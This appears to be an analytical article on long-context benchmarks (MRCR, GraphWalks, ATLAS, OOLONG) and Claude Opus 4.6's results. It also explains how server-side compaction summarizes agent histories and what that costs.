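The model must also find every correct node, which means ruling out all the others. Jain and Velingker studied this requirement in a different task, where models searched a word list for a sequence that met certain conditions. Most models did much worse when asked for all such sequences than when asked for one, even though the list contained only one. Opus 4.6 was an exception and did better.

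### Scoring a set of nodes

GraphWalks uses the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of returned nodes that are right, with recall, the share of right nodes that the model returned. Suppose there are 10 correct nodes, and the model returns 8, of which 6 are right. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.60, so

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

Doubling the overlap and dividing by the combined size of the two sets gives the same number: 2 × 6 / (8 + 10). MRCR uses the same formula but counts characters instead of nodes. Listing every node does not help, since a reply with 1,000 nodes that included all 10 correct ones would score only 20 / 1,010, or about 0.02.

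Partial credit matters here too. In Zou and Tang's tests on 256K problems, GLM-5.2 got 66.4% of the parents problems exactly right but scored 88.5% on F1, which gives partial credit. The 66.4% figure is the relevant one for someone who needs the complete list of files that depend on a piece of code.

A GraphWalks score is also hard to interpret without knowing the lengths of the problems it covers. Anthropic's GraphWalks 1M set has 100 problems of 256K tokens and 100 of 1,024K for each type of question, and the headline score averages all 200. A model that scored 80% on the shorter half and 50% overall would have scored 20% on the longer half. *TrajLong* (2026), a study of training on long inputs, instead averages results from problems of up to 128K tokens and problems of 128K to 256K.

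### Anthropic's changes to GraphWalks

Anthropic made three changes to the test before running it. The most important was to the scoring. Anthropic found many problems whose correct answer is an empty list, for instance because no arrow points to the node in question. OpenAI's suggested scoring gave every answer to these problems a zero, because recall is undefined when there are no nodes to find and the program set it to zero. Anthropic instead gave full marks for an empty list and zero for an answer that named any nodes.

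This could affect scores a lot. If a tenth of the problems had empty answers, a perfect model would score 90% under the original rule and 100% under Anthropic's. Anthropic does not report the actual share, so readers cannot convert its scores to the original scale.

The second change made the BFS question clearer. The original prompt asked for a search "with depth N" and for the nodes reachable "at that depth". Some models took this to mean all nodes up to that depth. In the six-edge example, such a model would answer a depth-2 question with a1, 7c, 52 and d0, when only 52 and d0 are correct. It would score 0.67 even though its search was correct. Anthropic's prompt asks for nodes at exactly depth N and tells the model to leave out intermediate nodes.

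Finally, Anthropic corrected 24 parents problems in which a node had an arrow to itself. The answer key counted the node as its own parent, although the instructions excluded it from the answer. All 24 were in prompts shorter than 128K tokens, so the correction did not affect the scores Anthropic reported for the 1M set.

These repairs are sensible because they stop the test from penalising right answers. But they also mean that Anthropic's GraphWalks results are not directly comparable with those of a developer using the original prompts and scoring.

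### Outside both tests

Neither test requires much knowledge or judgement. By contrast, a lawyer checking a set of contracts has to recognise that two clauses conflict, perhaps because one defines a word in an unusual way forty pages earlier. In MRCR, the last message states exactly which text to find, and that text is always there, so the test cannot measure whether a model would report that something is missing or make it up. GraphWalks comes closer to measuring this because some of its questions have empty answers, provided the scoring gives credit for them.

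Both tasks would also be easy for a computer program. Mai and Attia call MRCR "a computationally simple task", yet the best of the 11 models in their 2025 results scored only 0.256, on inputs of at most 128,000 words. An agent that can run code could write a short script to count the riddles about cars or trace the edges, and in real work that would often be the right approach, but MRCR and GraphWalks measure what a model can do by reading alone.

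Scores on these tests predict performance on some kinds of work better than others. Huang and colleagues describe tests such as MRCR and GraphWalks as covering "only a narrow slice of model behavior". They compared 26 models on basic skills, measured by these two tests and a third that involves combining scattered facts, and on applied tasks such as answering questions and understanding code. At 128K tokens, the two sets of scores shared 61% of their variation. The link was much weaker for code, so either score would be little help to a programmer choosing a model for a large codebase. The correlation between models' ranks on code and on MRCR was 0.07, and between code and GraphWalks it was 0.17. Neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

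Real documents also contain charts, images and scanned pages, which neither test includes. Mai and Attia list these among the gaps in their own set of benchmarks, along with realistic conversations and tool use. The last two matter most for agents, because their context consists partly of their own earlier work. After several hours, an agent's history may include a mistaken theory about a bug, edits based on that theory, and test results that disproved it. The agent has to work out which parts of this record are still valid. Neither test requires this, because nothing in an MRCR conversation later becomes false and the edges in a GraphWalks list never change.

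## How did Opus 4.6 score, and what was it compared with?

In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 was far better than the other models tested at finding the right passage in a long conversation. It also beat Sonnet 4.5 at tracing links through a long list, though it scored much lower on this task than on the first. The table gives the results from Anthropic's system card. MRCR v2 scores are mean match ratios for problems with eight needles, and GraphWalks scores are F1 scores, all as percentages. A dash means Anthropic gave no score.

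| Test | Opus 4.6, 64K thinking | Opus 4.6, max effort | Sonnet 4.5, 64K thinking | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, 256K bin | 91.9 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 45.4 | 58.5 | 63.9 |
| MRCR v2, 1M bin | 78.3 | 76.0 | 18.5 | 24.5 | 32.6 | – |
| GraphWalks BFS, 1M set | 41.2 | 38.7 | 25.6 | – | – | – |
| GraphWalks BFS, 256K problems only | 61.5 | 61.1 | 44.9 | – | – | – |
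| GraphWalks parents, 1M set | 71.1 | 72.0 | 50.2 | – | – | – |
| GraphWalks parents, 256K problems only | 95.1 | 95.4 | 81.0 | – | – | – |

The closest competitor in the 1M bin, Gemini 3 Flash, was more than 40 points behind. The GraphWalks table includes only one other model, Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't show how Opus 4.6 compared with other companies' models at following links. OpenAI had published GraphWalks scores for GPT-5.2, but only for prompts under 128K tokens.

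### Why both 76% and 78.3% circulate

Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% with extended thinking and a budget of 64,000 tokens, and 76.0% on the same test with adaptive thinking at max effort. Anthropic quoted 76.0% in its launch announcement. In March, when it made the million-token window generally available, it quoted 78.3% without naming the setting, so someone reading both announcements could easily think the model had improved.

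Anthropic has not explained why it chose 76% for the launch. It may have wanted to consistently report scores at max effort. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at max, and Anthropic put the lower score in its main results table "to avoid cherry-picking".

Max effort did not reliably help on the long-context tests. It raised the MRCR score by about one point in the 256K bin and lowered it by about two in the 1M bin. On the GraphWalks 1M set, it raised the score on parents problems by 0.9 points and lowered the score on BFS problems by 2.5. These differences are small for tests with only 100 or 200 problems, and Anthropic published no error margins for them.

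Sonnet 4.5 does not support adaptive thinking, so its 18.5% comes from the 64K setting. Opus 4.6's 78.3% is the better figure to compare it with, because it comes from the same setting. The launch announcement used Opus 4.6's max-effort score instead, which made the gap look slightly smaller.

### Sonnet 4.5 and the missing Opus 4.5

The 18.5% is Sonnet 4.5's score. The table does not include Opus 4.5, the model that Opus 4.6 replaced. According to the timeline in *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a 200,000-token window, while Sonnet 4.5 had offered a million tokens in beta since September. Sonnet 4.5 was therefore the latest Claude model before Opus 4.6 that could accept prompts of this length.

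Anthropic's wording made it easy to mistake Sonnet 4.5 for Opus 4.6's direct predecessor, Opus 4.5. It wrote that Opus 4.6 "performs markedly better than its predecessors" and then gave Sonnet 4.5's score as the example. Some news reports then called Sonnet 4.5 the predecessor. Buntz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window*, reported that the model's predecessor scored just 18.5%, and only later identified it as Sonnet 4.5. The same article then calls Opus 4.5 the predecessor when discussing a different test. The summary box of The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* also calls Sonnet 4.5 the predecessor, although the article's main text correctly describes it as a smaller model and names Opus 4.5 as the previous flagship.

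These results don't include a score for Opus 4.5, so they don't show how much the Opus line improved between November and February. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 "picks up buried details that even Opus 4.5 would miss", but it published no long-context score to support this. A partial comparison with Opus 4.5 was possible, because some of the prompts in the 256K bin are short enough for a 200,000-token window.

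Opus 4.6 is also both newer and larger than Sonnet 4.5, so comparing the two doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released twelve days after Opus 4.6, helps to separate them. According to Anthropic's system card, Sonnet 4.6 with 64K thinking scored 90.6% in the 256K bin and 65.1% in the 1M bin. Its 1M score was 46.6 points higher than Sonnet 4.5's, while Opus 4.6's was 59.8 points higher. Sonnet 4.6 therefore achieved more than three quarters of Opus 4.6's improvement, which suggests that most of the improvement came from changes between generations and not from the larger model.

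Sonnet 4.5 scored 10.8% in the 256K bin, lower than its 18.5% in the 1M bin, even though the prompts were much shorter. Anthropic gives no reason for this. Opus 4.6 did much better at both lengths. Since Sonnet 4.5 was already failing most of this test at 128K to 256K tokens, the extra length alone cannot explain the gap between the two models in the 1M bin.

### Where the competitors' scores came from

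Anthropic took the MRCR scores for Google's and OpenAI's models from Context Arena, an outside website that tests models from different companies. The Gemini models ran at a high thinking setting and GPT-5.2 at "xhigh", its maximum. Opus 4.6's scores are averages of five runs, but Anthropic does not give the number of runs for the other scores in the table. GPT-5.2 has no score in the 1M bin because its context window was 400,000 tokens.

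Google and Context Arena reported similar scores for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens. Google's figure was 26.3%, according to Buntz, and Context Arena's was 24.5%. Google also reported 77% at 128,000 tokens. Buntz describes this as roughly in line with Opus 4.6's score, but that score was for prompts at least four times as long.

GPT-5.2's score in the 256K bin varies more by source. Context Arena's figure is 63.9%. Anthropic adds a second figure of 70.0%, which it attributes to OpenAI's announcement of the model, but the results table in that announcement gives 77.0%.

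*Long Context Benchmarks* attributes such discrepancies to differences in reasoning effort, averaging method and other settings. Averaging OpenAI's published numbers cannot produce the 70.0%, because GPT-5.2 scored at least 85.6% in every shorter bin, so any average that included those bins would be higher than 77.0%. It is unclear where the 70.0% came from.

In the 256K bin, Opus 4.6 at 64K thinking leads GPT-5.2 by 28 points using Context Arena's figure for GPT-5.2, and by about 15 using OpenAI's. The second comparison relies on each developer's own result, and developers can choose favourable conditions. OpenAI notes that it ran its tests in a research environment whose output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

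Mai and Attia found cases of worse reporting in 2025, such as Meta's results for Llama 4, which did not specify which version of the needle-in-a-haystack test Meta had used. Anthropic described its version of MRCR in detail, so readers can at least tell which published scores can be compared with its own.

Opus 4.6 kept its lead in the 1M bin after OpenAI's next major release, GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026 with a window of about a million tokens. According to the OpenAI figures collected in *Long Context Benchmarks*, GPT-5.4 scored 79.3% in the 256K bin, 57.5% on prompts of 256K to 512K and 36.6% on prompts of 512K to 1M. This supports Anthropic's statement in March that Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any frontier model at that length.

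### What outsiders can rerun

Some problems in the 1M bin exceed the public context window, so outsiders can run only those that fit. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6's score on these problems was within one point of its score on the full set, so excluding the overlong ones barely changes the result.

Anthropic did not publish how many problems fit for Opus 4.6. For Sonnet 4.6, it reported that 54 problems fit with 64K thinking but only 29 at max effort, presumably because max effort needs more room for reasoning. The whole bin has about 99 problems, by the count that Huang and colleagues used.

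Leaving out the longest problems changed Sonnet 4.6's results much more, raising its score from 65.1% to 71.3% with 64K thinking and from 65.8% to 77.8% at max effort. This could mean Opus 4.6 was less sensitive to length near the limit of the window. But with only 29 problems, each is worth more than three points, so a few unusual ones could produce much of the difference.

If a similar number of problems fit in Opus 4.6's context window, an outside test would have a standard error of up to about six points with 54 problems, or about eight with 29. Either test could distinguish 78% from Sonnet 4.5's 18.5%, but not from 76%. Running 54 prompts averaging 700,000 tokens once would cost about $380 in input tokens during the beta, or $190 after Anthropic dropped the surcharge.

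GraphWalks is harder to check because none of the 1,024K problems fit in the public API's context window. Outsiders can repeat only the 256K half of the 1M set, so Anthropic reports that half separately. Opus 4.6's results were weakest on the longer half, which outsiders can't run.

### Was it a "qualitative shift"?

Anthropic called the MRCR result a "qualitative shift" in how much context a model can use "while maintaining peak performance". For retrieval, the "qualitative shift" part of this claim is well supported, because the score in the 1M bin roughly quadrupled, from 18.5% for Sonnet 4.5 to 78.3% for Opus 4.6.

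The improvement may have been even larger without partial credit. If inexact answers earned 0.12 on average, the lowest value calculated from Zou and Tang's tests of other models, Opus 4.6 would have got about 75% of the problems exactly right and Sonnet 4.5 about 7%, a tenfold difference.

The words "while maintaining peak performance" overstate the result. With 64K thinking, Opus 4.6 dropped from 91.9% in the 256K bin to 78.3% in the 1M bin, losing about 15% of its score. Gemini 3 Pro lost 46% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. Opus 4.6 still had context rot, though much less than these two models. Buntz nevertheless wrote that the model could use its full window without the degradation seen in earlier models.

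The GraphWalks results give less support for a qualitative shift. On the 1M set, Opus 4.6 scored 41.2% on BFS problems, which require following links over several steps, and 71.1% on parents problems, which require only one step. These scores were 15.6 and 20.9 points higher than Sonnet 4.5's. The share of credit lost fell by 21% on BFS and 42% on parents problems, compared with 73% on MRCR.

Scores also fall steeply as problems get longer, which these averages don't show. Each 1M score is an average over equal numbers of 256K and 1,024K problems, so Opus 4.6's BFS score on the 1,024K problems works out to 2 × 41.2 − 61.5 = 20.9. The next table applies the same calculation to the other scores and adds Sonnet 4.6.

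| Model and setting | BFS, 256K | BFS, 1,024K | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1,024K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, 64K thinking | 44.9 | 6.3 | 81.0 | 19.4 |
| Opus 4.6, 64K thinking | 61.5 | 20.9 | 95.1 | 47.1 |
| Opus 4.6, max effort | 61.1 | 16.3 | 95.4 | 48.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6, max effort | 74.5 | 73.1 | 97.9 | 74.9 |

At 1,024K tokens, Opus 4.6 scored more than three times as high as Sonnet 4.5 on BFS problems and more than twice as high on parents problems. It still earned only about a fifth of the credit on BFS problems and half on parents problems. Its score on parents problems was close to perfect at 256K, so most of its errors on them appeared only at the longer length.

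At max effort, the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 scored almost as well on BFS at 1,024K tokens as at 256K, and its score at 1,024K was more than four times Opus 4.6's. Anthropic called Sonnet 4.6 its best model for reasoning about graphs in long contexts. Yet at the same effort setting, it scored about ten points below Opus 4.6 on MRCR in the 1M bin. Anthropic does not explain this reversal. Because one model can be better than another at finding a passage but worse at following links, Opus 4.6's MRCR score is not a measure of long-context ability in general. Sonnet 4.6's BFS score also shows that the task at this length was not too hard for every model of the time.

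At launch, Anthropic made the broader claim that Opus 4.6 was "better at reasoning after absorbing that information". The GraphWalks scores support this when Opus 4.6 is compared with Sonnet 4.5. In March, Anthropic went further and told developers that they no longer needed to summarize and clear context, as long tasks had previously required. The February scores do not justify such general advice. An agent could often rely on the full window to find one clearly specified passage, but it still had good reason to work with a shorter context when it had to connect facts scattered across a million tokens.

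## Do tests by outside researchers agree?

Anthropic compared its own MRCR score for Opus 4.6 with Context Arena's scores for competitors, a practice that *Long Context Benchmarks* warns against. It is fairer for one team to run every model on the same problems. In May 2026, Huang and colleagues at Fudan University and Meituan, a Chinese delivery and technology company, tested 26 models this way, none of them Meituan's, on a set of 6,438 problems called ATLAS.

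Opus 4.6 came first on inputs of up to a million tokens, and its performance fell less than any other model's as the inputs grew. This supports Anthropic's claim that the model handles long inputs unusually well. The evidence is weaker for work on real documents, and a smaller outside study found that Opus 4.6 did very badly at counting things in long inputs.

### The ATLAS problems

Huang and colleagues sort long-context work into eight abilities and test them with nine existing benchmarks, some of which they extended to new lengths. The first three abilities in the table are basic skills, for which the prompt contains everything the model needs. The next four are applied tasks, which also require the model to use outside knowledge, follow instructions or keep track of a conversation. The remaining ability, working with real documents, is its own group.

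| Ability | Benchmark | What the model must do | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | MRCR, eight needles | Reproduce one of eight replies to identical requests | 792 |
| Aggregation | OOLONG, synthetic part | Combine facts scattered through the input | 800 |
| Reasoning | GraphWalks | Trace links through a list of edges | 800 |
| Question answering | LOFT and HELMET | Pick out the passages that answer a question | 800 |
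| Learning from examples | HELMET | Label a new item after reading many labelled ones | 800 |
| Code | LongCodeBench | Answer questions about a codebase, or fix it | 1,043 |
| Memory | AMemBench | Recall details of a long conversation | 800 |
| Real documents | LongBench-v2 and AA-LCR | Answer questions about documents, or reason across several | 603 |

Most of the benchmarks have about 100 problems at each of eight lengths, which double from 8K to 1M tokens. The code problems start at 32K, because a whole repository can't sensibly be made shorter than that. The real documents keep their original lengths, since padding or cutting them would change the task.

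Huang and colleagues left out summarizing because they don't trust automatic marking of long summaries. They also used language models to write the conversations in the memory test, which they acknowledge may favour models similar to those writers.

Few outsiders could afford to repeat the study. A full run uses about 1.7 billion input tokens per model, which would cost roughly $8,600 at Opus 4.6's standard price, without caching and not counting output. The million-token problems account for about 45% of those input tokens.

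### From a curve to a single score

For each ability with fixed lengths, Huang and colleagues plot a model's score against input length and measure the area under the curve. They join neighbouring points with straight lines, multiply the average score on each stretch by its width, add up the results and divide by the full range of lengths. With s₀ to sₙ for the scores at lengths L₀ to Lₙ, the area score is

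Σ (Lᵢ₊₁ − Lᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁) / 2, divided by (Lₙ − L₀)

Suppose a model scores 90 at 8K, 80 at 128K and 40 at 1,024K. From 8K to 128K, its average of 85 times the width of 120 gives 10,200. From 128K to 1,024K, its average of 60 times the width of 896 gives 53,760. Dividing the sum, 63,960, by the full range of 1,016 gives an area score of 63. The plain average of the three scores is 70. The area score is lower because the interval from 128K to 1,024K, where the model does worse, makes up most of the range.

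When all eight lengths are included, the stretch from 512K to 1,024K makes up half of the range. The result at 512K counts for 38% of the area score and the result at 1,024K for only 25%. An ATLAS score "at 1M" therefore combines results from 8K to a million tokens, and is usually higher than the model's score on million-token inputs alone.

To get an overall score, Huang and colleagues average the abilities within each group and take the harmonic mean of the three groups:

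3 / (1/B + 1/A + 1/D)

Here B stands for basic skills, A for applied tasks and D for documents. The harmonic mean penalises a serious weakness in any group, so a model with group scores of 90, 90 and 30 gets 54, although its ordinary average is 70.

Context Arena also ranks models by area. In June 2026, Uzar (2026) announced on its behalf that Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, had come second on GDM-MRCRv2, an eight-needle test that is apparently Google DeepMind's version of MRCR. But that ranking only went up to 128K tokens, so it can't verify the results Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6 at a million.

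### Opus 4.6's results in ATLAS

Huang and colleagues ran each model at its developer's recommended settings, which for Opus 4.6 meant max effort. The table gives the overall scores for both ranges. The last column shows the share of its score that each model lost when the range grew from 128K to 1M.

| Model | Overall, 8K–128K | Overall, 8K–1M | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% |
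| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.0 | 62.6 | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.9 | 25.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro led up to 128K by less than a point, which is smaller than the margin of error of about 1.5 points on each score. Opus 4.6 led in the longer range by two points, roughly the margin of error on the difference. Most of the other models were well behind these two in both ranges. Opus 4.6 stayed first in the longer range when either short or long inputs got more weight.

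Opus 4.6 came first overall in that range without coming first in any of the three groups.

| Model, 8K–1M | Basic skills | Applied tasks | Real documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.2 | 64.0 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.3 | 66.4 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6 | 56.3 | 72.5 |

Opus 4.6 won because it was not weak in any of the three groups of tasks. GPT-5.5 was slightly better at the basic skills but almost eight points worse at applied tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a little better at applied tasks and documents but 11 points worse at the basic skills. Opus 4.6 would also come first on an ordinary average of the three groups, so its win does not depend on the harmonic mean.

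Huang and colleagues say that, on single abilities in the longer range, Opus 4.6 had "a slight edge" over Gemini 3.1 Pro in retrieval and reasoning, while Gemini was better at question answering and on LongBench-v2. "Slight" seems too weak a word for an 11-point difference across the basic skills. Gemini's retrieval score fell from 85.0 to 49.7 when the range grew to 1M.

The 8.5% loss slightly understates Opus 4.6's decline because it includes the document score, which is the same number in both ranges. Opus 4.6 lost 13% on basic skills and 12% on applied tasks. The document score lowers the other models' losses too, so it does not affect the ranking.

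### Exact marking and missing text

The retrieval scores in ATLAS (Huang et al.) look much lower than those developers publish, mainly because ATLAS gives no partial credit on MRCR. Its scores also cover every length from 8K up, while Anthropic's 78.3% for Opus 4.6 covers only the 1M bin, so that figure cannot be compared with Gemini's 49.7 in ATLAS.

When an input is too long for a model's context window, the ATLAS software cuts out the middle and sends only the beginning and the end. This is a reasonable way to measure what a customer would get, but the model can't find a passage that the software has removed.

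The overall score of Opus 4.5, which has a 200,000-token window, fell 18%, from 66.4 on the 128K problems to 54.4 on the 256K problems. A full 256K input has 262,144 tokens, so the software had to remove at least 24% of it, and more if it left room for an answer. If each question depended on one passage at a random position, the cut alone would make about 24% of the questions unanswerable, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 4.5 read less accurately. At 1M, the software had to remove about four fifths of the text.

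Huang and colleagues acknowledge that scores past 128K reflect both real weakness and inputs too long for the model's window. But missing text doesn't explain every large drop. GLM-4.7, whose window is about as large as Opus 4.5's, fell from 30.1 to 7.0 at the same step, a 77% loss, when it was missing perhaps a quarter of the text.

The cuts also affect the average. The 26 models lost 24.3% on average between the two ranges, almost three times as much as Opus 4.6, but many of them had windows far smaller than a million tokens. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, with windows of about a million tokens, lost about 14%. Opus 4.6 still lost less than they did, but by a smaller margin than it beat the average.

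Even Opus 4.6 may have missed some text, because the longest ATLAS inputs, like those in Anthropic's 1M bin, slightly exceed its public window.

### Counting with OOLONG

Retrieval tests require a model to find the relevant part of a mostly irrelevant input, whereas in OOLONG, a benchmark for combining information, nearly every line can matter. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, tested Opus 4.6 on a part of OOLONG where the model must sort a list of short questions into types. In one problem of 131K tokens, the model had to count how many of 3,182 questions asked about an entity, and the right answer was 521. Missing or misclassifying a single question makes the count wrong.

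Ehrlich and Blackman dated their paper 14 February 2026, nine days after Anthropic released the model. They ran Opus 4.6 alone, inside Claude Code, and inside Volt, a coding agent they built from the open-source OpenCode. Claude Code and Volt could both hand simple subtasks to Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model. The inputs ranged from 8K to 1M tokens.

On its own, Opus 4.6 averaged 45.6 out of 100 across all lengths. Claude Code raised the average to 70.3 and Volt to 74.8. Without an agent, its score dropped steeply past 65K tokens and was below 20 at the longest lengths. The table shows how many points each agent added.

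| Input length | Claude Code | Volt |
|---|---|---|
| 8K | +13.1 | +11.2 |
| 16K | +26.3 | +25.0 |
| 256K | +8.5 | +18.5 |
| 512K | +29.8 | +42.4 |
| 1M | +47.0 | +51.3 |

Claude Code was slightly ahead up to 16K, and Volt led at every length from 32K upwards. Claude Code added 26 points to the model's score at 16K but under nine at 256K. The model's score without it was already falling steeply at that length, so Claude Code's score must have fallen too. The paper does not give the number of problems remaining at each length, so it is hard to tell how much of this is noise.

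The agents did better largely because they avoided reading the whole list at once. Claude Code usually read the file piece by piece or wrote scripts to split it up. Volt has a tool called LLM-Map that sends each item to a separate model call, 16 at a time, and retries any call whose reply has the wrong format. An ordinary script can then count the results. The full list never enters Opus 4.6's context, so the list's length hardly matters. For this kind of counting, the million-token window helped much less than a program that kept the data out of it.

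Ehrlich and Blackman work for Voltropy, the company that makes Volt, so they had an interest in the result. They released Volt's code so that others could check it. But they tested only one type of task, labelling many independent items, and LLM-Map suits it almost perfectly. Volt's lead of 4.5 points is therefore weak evidence of how the two agents compare on work that is harder to split into independent parts. The collapse of the model on its own matters more for judging the context window. It does not favour either agent, though the low baseline makes both agents' gains look larger.

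OOLONG draws on public data, and Opus 4.6's reasoning showed that it sometimes recognised the source and answered from memory. On the problem with 3,182 questions, Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, wrote that it had matched every question to the labelled dataset and so had the exact count. Ehrlich and Blackman discarded every problem where they saw signs of this. This nearly doubled Volt's lead over Claude Code, from 2.3 points to 4.5, because Claude Code's average fell from 72.0 to 70.3 while Volt's rose from 74.3 to 74.8.

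Discarding those answers was right, since a remembered answer is not evidence of reading. But the makers of one of the two products made that decision themselves, although they published the scores from before and after. They could not apply the same filter to the model alone because they had no reasoning text from those runs. The model's scores may therefore include some remembered answers, and its true ability to count may have been even lower than those scores suggest.

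ATLAS also takes its aggregation problems from OOLONG, so memorization may have inflated some scores on those problems. Huang and colleagues mention the general risk that public benchmarks leak into training data, but they don't describe a filter like Ehrlich and Blackman's.

The two studies are hard to reconcile on aggregation. If Opus 4.6 scored below 20 at both 512K and 1M, its area score for aggregation could not exceed 50, even with perfect results at every shorter length. To reach its average of 77.2 for basic skills in ATLAS, it would have needed to average about 91 on retrieval and reasoning. That is very unlikely, because in Anthropic's tests at max effort it scored 16% and 49% on the two kinds of GraphWalks problem at 1,024K.

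Opus 4.6 probably did much better on OOLONG in ATLAS than in Ehrlich and Blackman's runs. The amount of reasoning is a likely cause. Huang and colleagues used max effort, whereas Ehrlich and Blackman do not give the setting for the model alone and may have run it with little or no thinking. Across ATLAS, models that reasoned before answering tended to lose less when the range grew to 1M tokens. Of these 15 models, 11 lost less than 25%, while the models that did not reason first lost between 19.8% and 60.5%. Huang and colleagues caution that the models also differ in their training, so reasoning may not explain the smaller losses.

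### From retrieval to useful work

Anthropic promoted the large window with a retrieval score, so a buyer needs to know how well retrieval predicts performance on other tasks. The 26 models ranked fairly similarly on retrieval and on several applied tasks at 128K. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.80 between retrieval and learning from examples, 0.70 for question answering and 0.69 for memory, but close to zero for code.

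These figures come from models with overall scores from 33 to 78. Most tests can separate a very weak model from a very strong one, but they are less help in choosing between two good ones. For 15 of the 26 models, the rank on basic skills at 128K differed from the rank on applied tasks by at least four places. GPT-5.2 ranked 3rd on basic skills but 12th on applied tasks, while Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked 18th and 6th. Kimi K2.6 scored only 35.6 on retrieval but 95.2 on learning from examples.

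Basic and applied scores shared 61% of their variance at 128K and 73% when the range extended to 1M. Part of that increase may be an artefact of truncation, since a model with a small window loses text in both kinds of task.

ATLAS results can also be used to compare Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, a comparison Anthropic left out. Both models could read the whole input up to 128K tokens, so missing text can't explain any difference between them at those lengths.

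| Group, 8K–128K | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Gain | Margin of error on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic skills | 69.1 | 89.0 | 19.8 | 2.4 |
| Applied tasks | 69.5 | 72.9 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Real documents, at original lengths | 71.0 | 71.7 | 0.7 | 5.2 |

Opus 4.6 was far better than Opus 4.5 at the basic skills, slightly better at applied tasks and not measurably better on real documents. Huang and colleagues ran Opus 4.5 at high effort and Opus 4.6 at max, so even the gain in basic skills may be partly due to the difference in effort.

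Of the tests in ATLAS, the document tests are closest to what people do with a long context window. LongBench-v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions on single and multiple documents, long dialogues, code and tables, with contexts from 8,000 to 2 million words. AA-LCR has 100 questions that require analysis across several documents. With so few questions, a real improvement of three or four points could easily go unnoticed, but one of 20 points could not. On this evidence, a lawyer or analyst whose files already fitted into Opus 4.5's window had little reason to expect that the jump in retrieval scores would carry over to their work.

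## How does compaction work?

An agent that adds 9,000 tokens to its context every turn fills a 200,000-token window in 22 turns and a million-token window in 111. A larger window delays the limit, but the history keeps growing as long as the work continues. Compaction lets the task continue by replacing the older part of the conversation with a model-written summary. It also keeps the input short, which limits context rot.

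In November 2025, before Opus 4.6, Anthropic added an earlier form of compaction to the Python and TypeScript libraries that developers use to call its models. The library ran on the developer's own computer, counted the tokens and requested a summary at 100,000 by default. It could badly overcount after a web search, because it included cached text that the server had read several times during the search. Anthropic's *Context editing* gives an example in which the context might hold only 63,000 tokens, but the library would count 334,400 and compact far too early. The version released with Opus 4.6 runs on Anthropic's servers, so developers no longer need a library to count tokens.

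### What happens at the threshold

Server-side compaction begins when a request's input exceeds a token threshold, according to Anthropic's guide, *Compaction*. The default threshold is 150,000 tokens, and developers can set it as low as 50,000. Before answering, Claude summarizes the conversation so far. The server puts this summary in a compaction block at the start of the reply, and Claude continues from the summary instead of the full history.

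The developer's program adds the whole reply to its list of messages. On the next request, the API ignores everything before the compaction block, so the developer can delete the old messages or keep them as a record. When the context reaches the threshold again, Claude writes a new summary that covers the previous summary and everything since. If Claude is using one of Anthropic's server tools, such as web search, the server checks the threshold before each step, so a single request can include several compactions.

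The default compaction threshold is 15% of Opus 4.6's full context window, so a developer who wants both compaction and a million tokens of context has to raise it.

### What the model is told to write

The short default prompt tells Claude that the summary will replace the history, which may no longer be accessible, and should let the work continue. It asks for anything helpful, such as the state of the task, the next steps and what Claude has learned. The earlier library version was more prescriptive. It asked for a summary under five headings and specifically requested failed approaches, the reasons for decisions and any promises made to the user.

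Developers can write their own instructions, but these replace the default prompt completely. One of Anthropic's examples is a single sentence telling Claude to focus on code snippets, variable names and technical decisions. A developer who used only that sentence would no longer be asking Claude for the next steps, though Claude might include them anyway.

Exact wording often matters most in the last few messages, so a summary is a poor substitute for them. Developers can tell the API to pause once the summary is finished. Their program can then add recent messages back word for word, or insert a reminder of important instructions, before Claude continues.

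Developers can also use the pause to enforce a token budget. In Anthropic's sample code, the threshold is 100,000 tokens and the budget is 3 million. The program counts compactions, and after the thirtieth it prompts Claude to finish its current work and describe the final state.

### Paying for the summary

Writing the summary takes an extra pass through the model, which Anthropic bills and counts towards rate limits. In the guide's example, Claude reads 180,000 tokens and writes a 3,500-token summary. It then reads 23,000 tokens of shortened context and writes a 1,000-token reply. At Opus 4.6's standard prices, the summary costs 99 cents and the reply costs 14 cents.

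The main token counts in the API's response leave out the compaction pass. In this example they cover only the 14-cent reply, so a developer who used them to track spending would miss most of the $1.13 bill. The full amount appears in a separate list of passes.

Answering from the full history would have cost about 93 cents, so compaction makes this request 20 cents more expensive. Without caching, the next request costs 79 cents less because it sends 157,000 fewer tokens of history.

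### A session of 100 turns

The savings are larger over a long session because each turn resends all the earlier ones. Suppose an agent works for 100 turns and each turn adds 9,000 tokens. The first request contains 9,000 tokens, the second 18,000 and the last 900,000. With t tokens per turn and n turns, the total input is

t × n(n + 1)/2 = 9,000 × 100 × 101/2 = 45.45 million tokens

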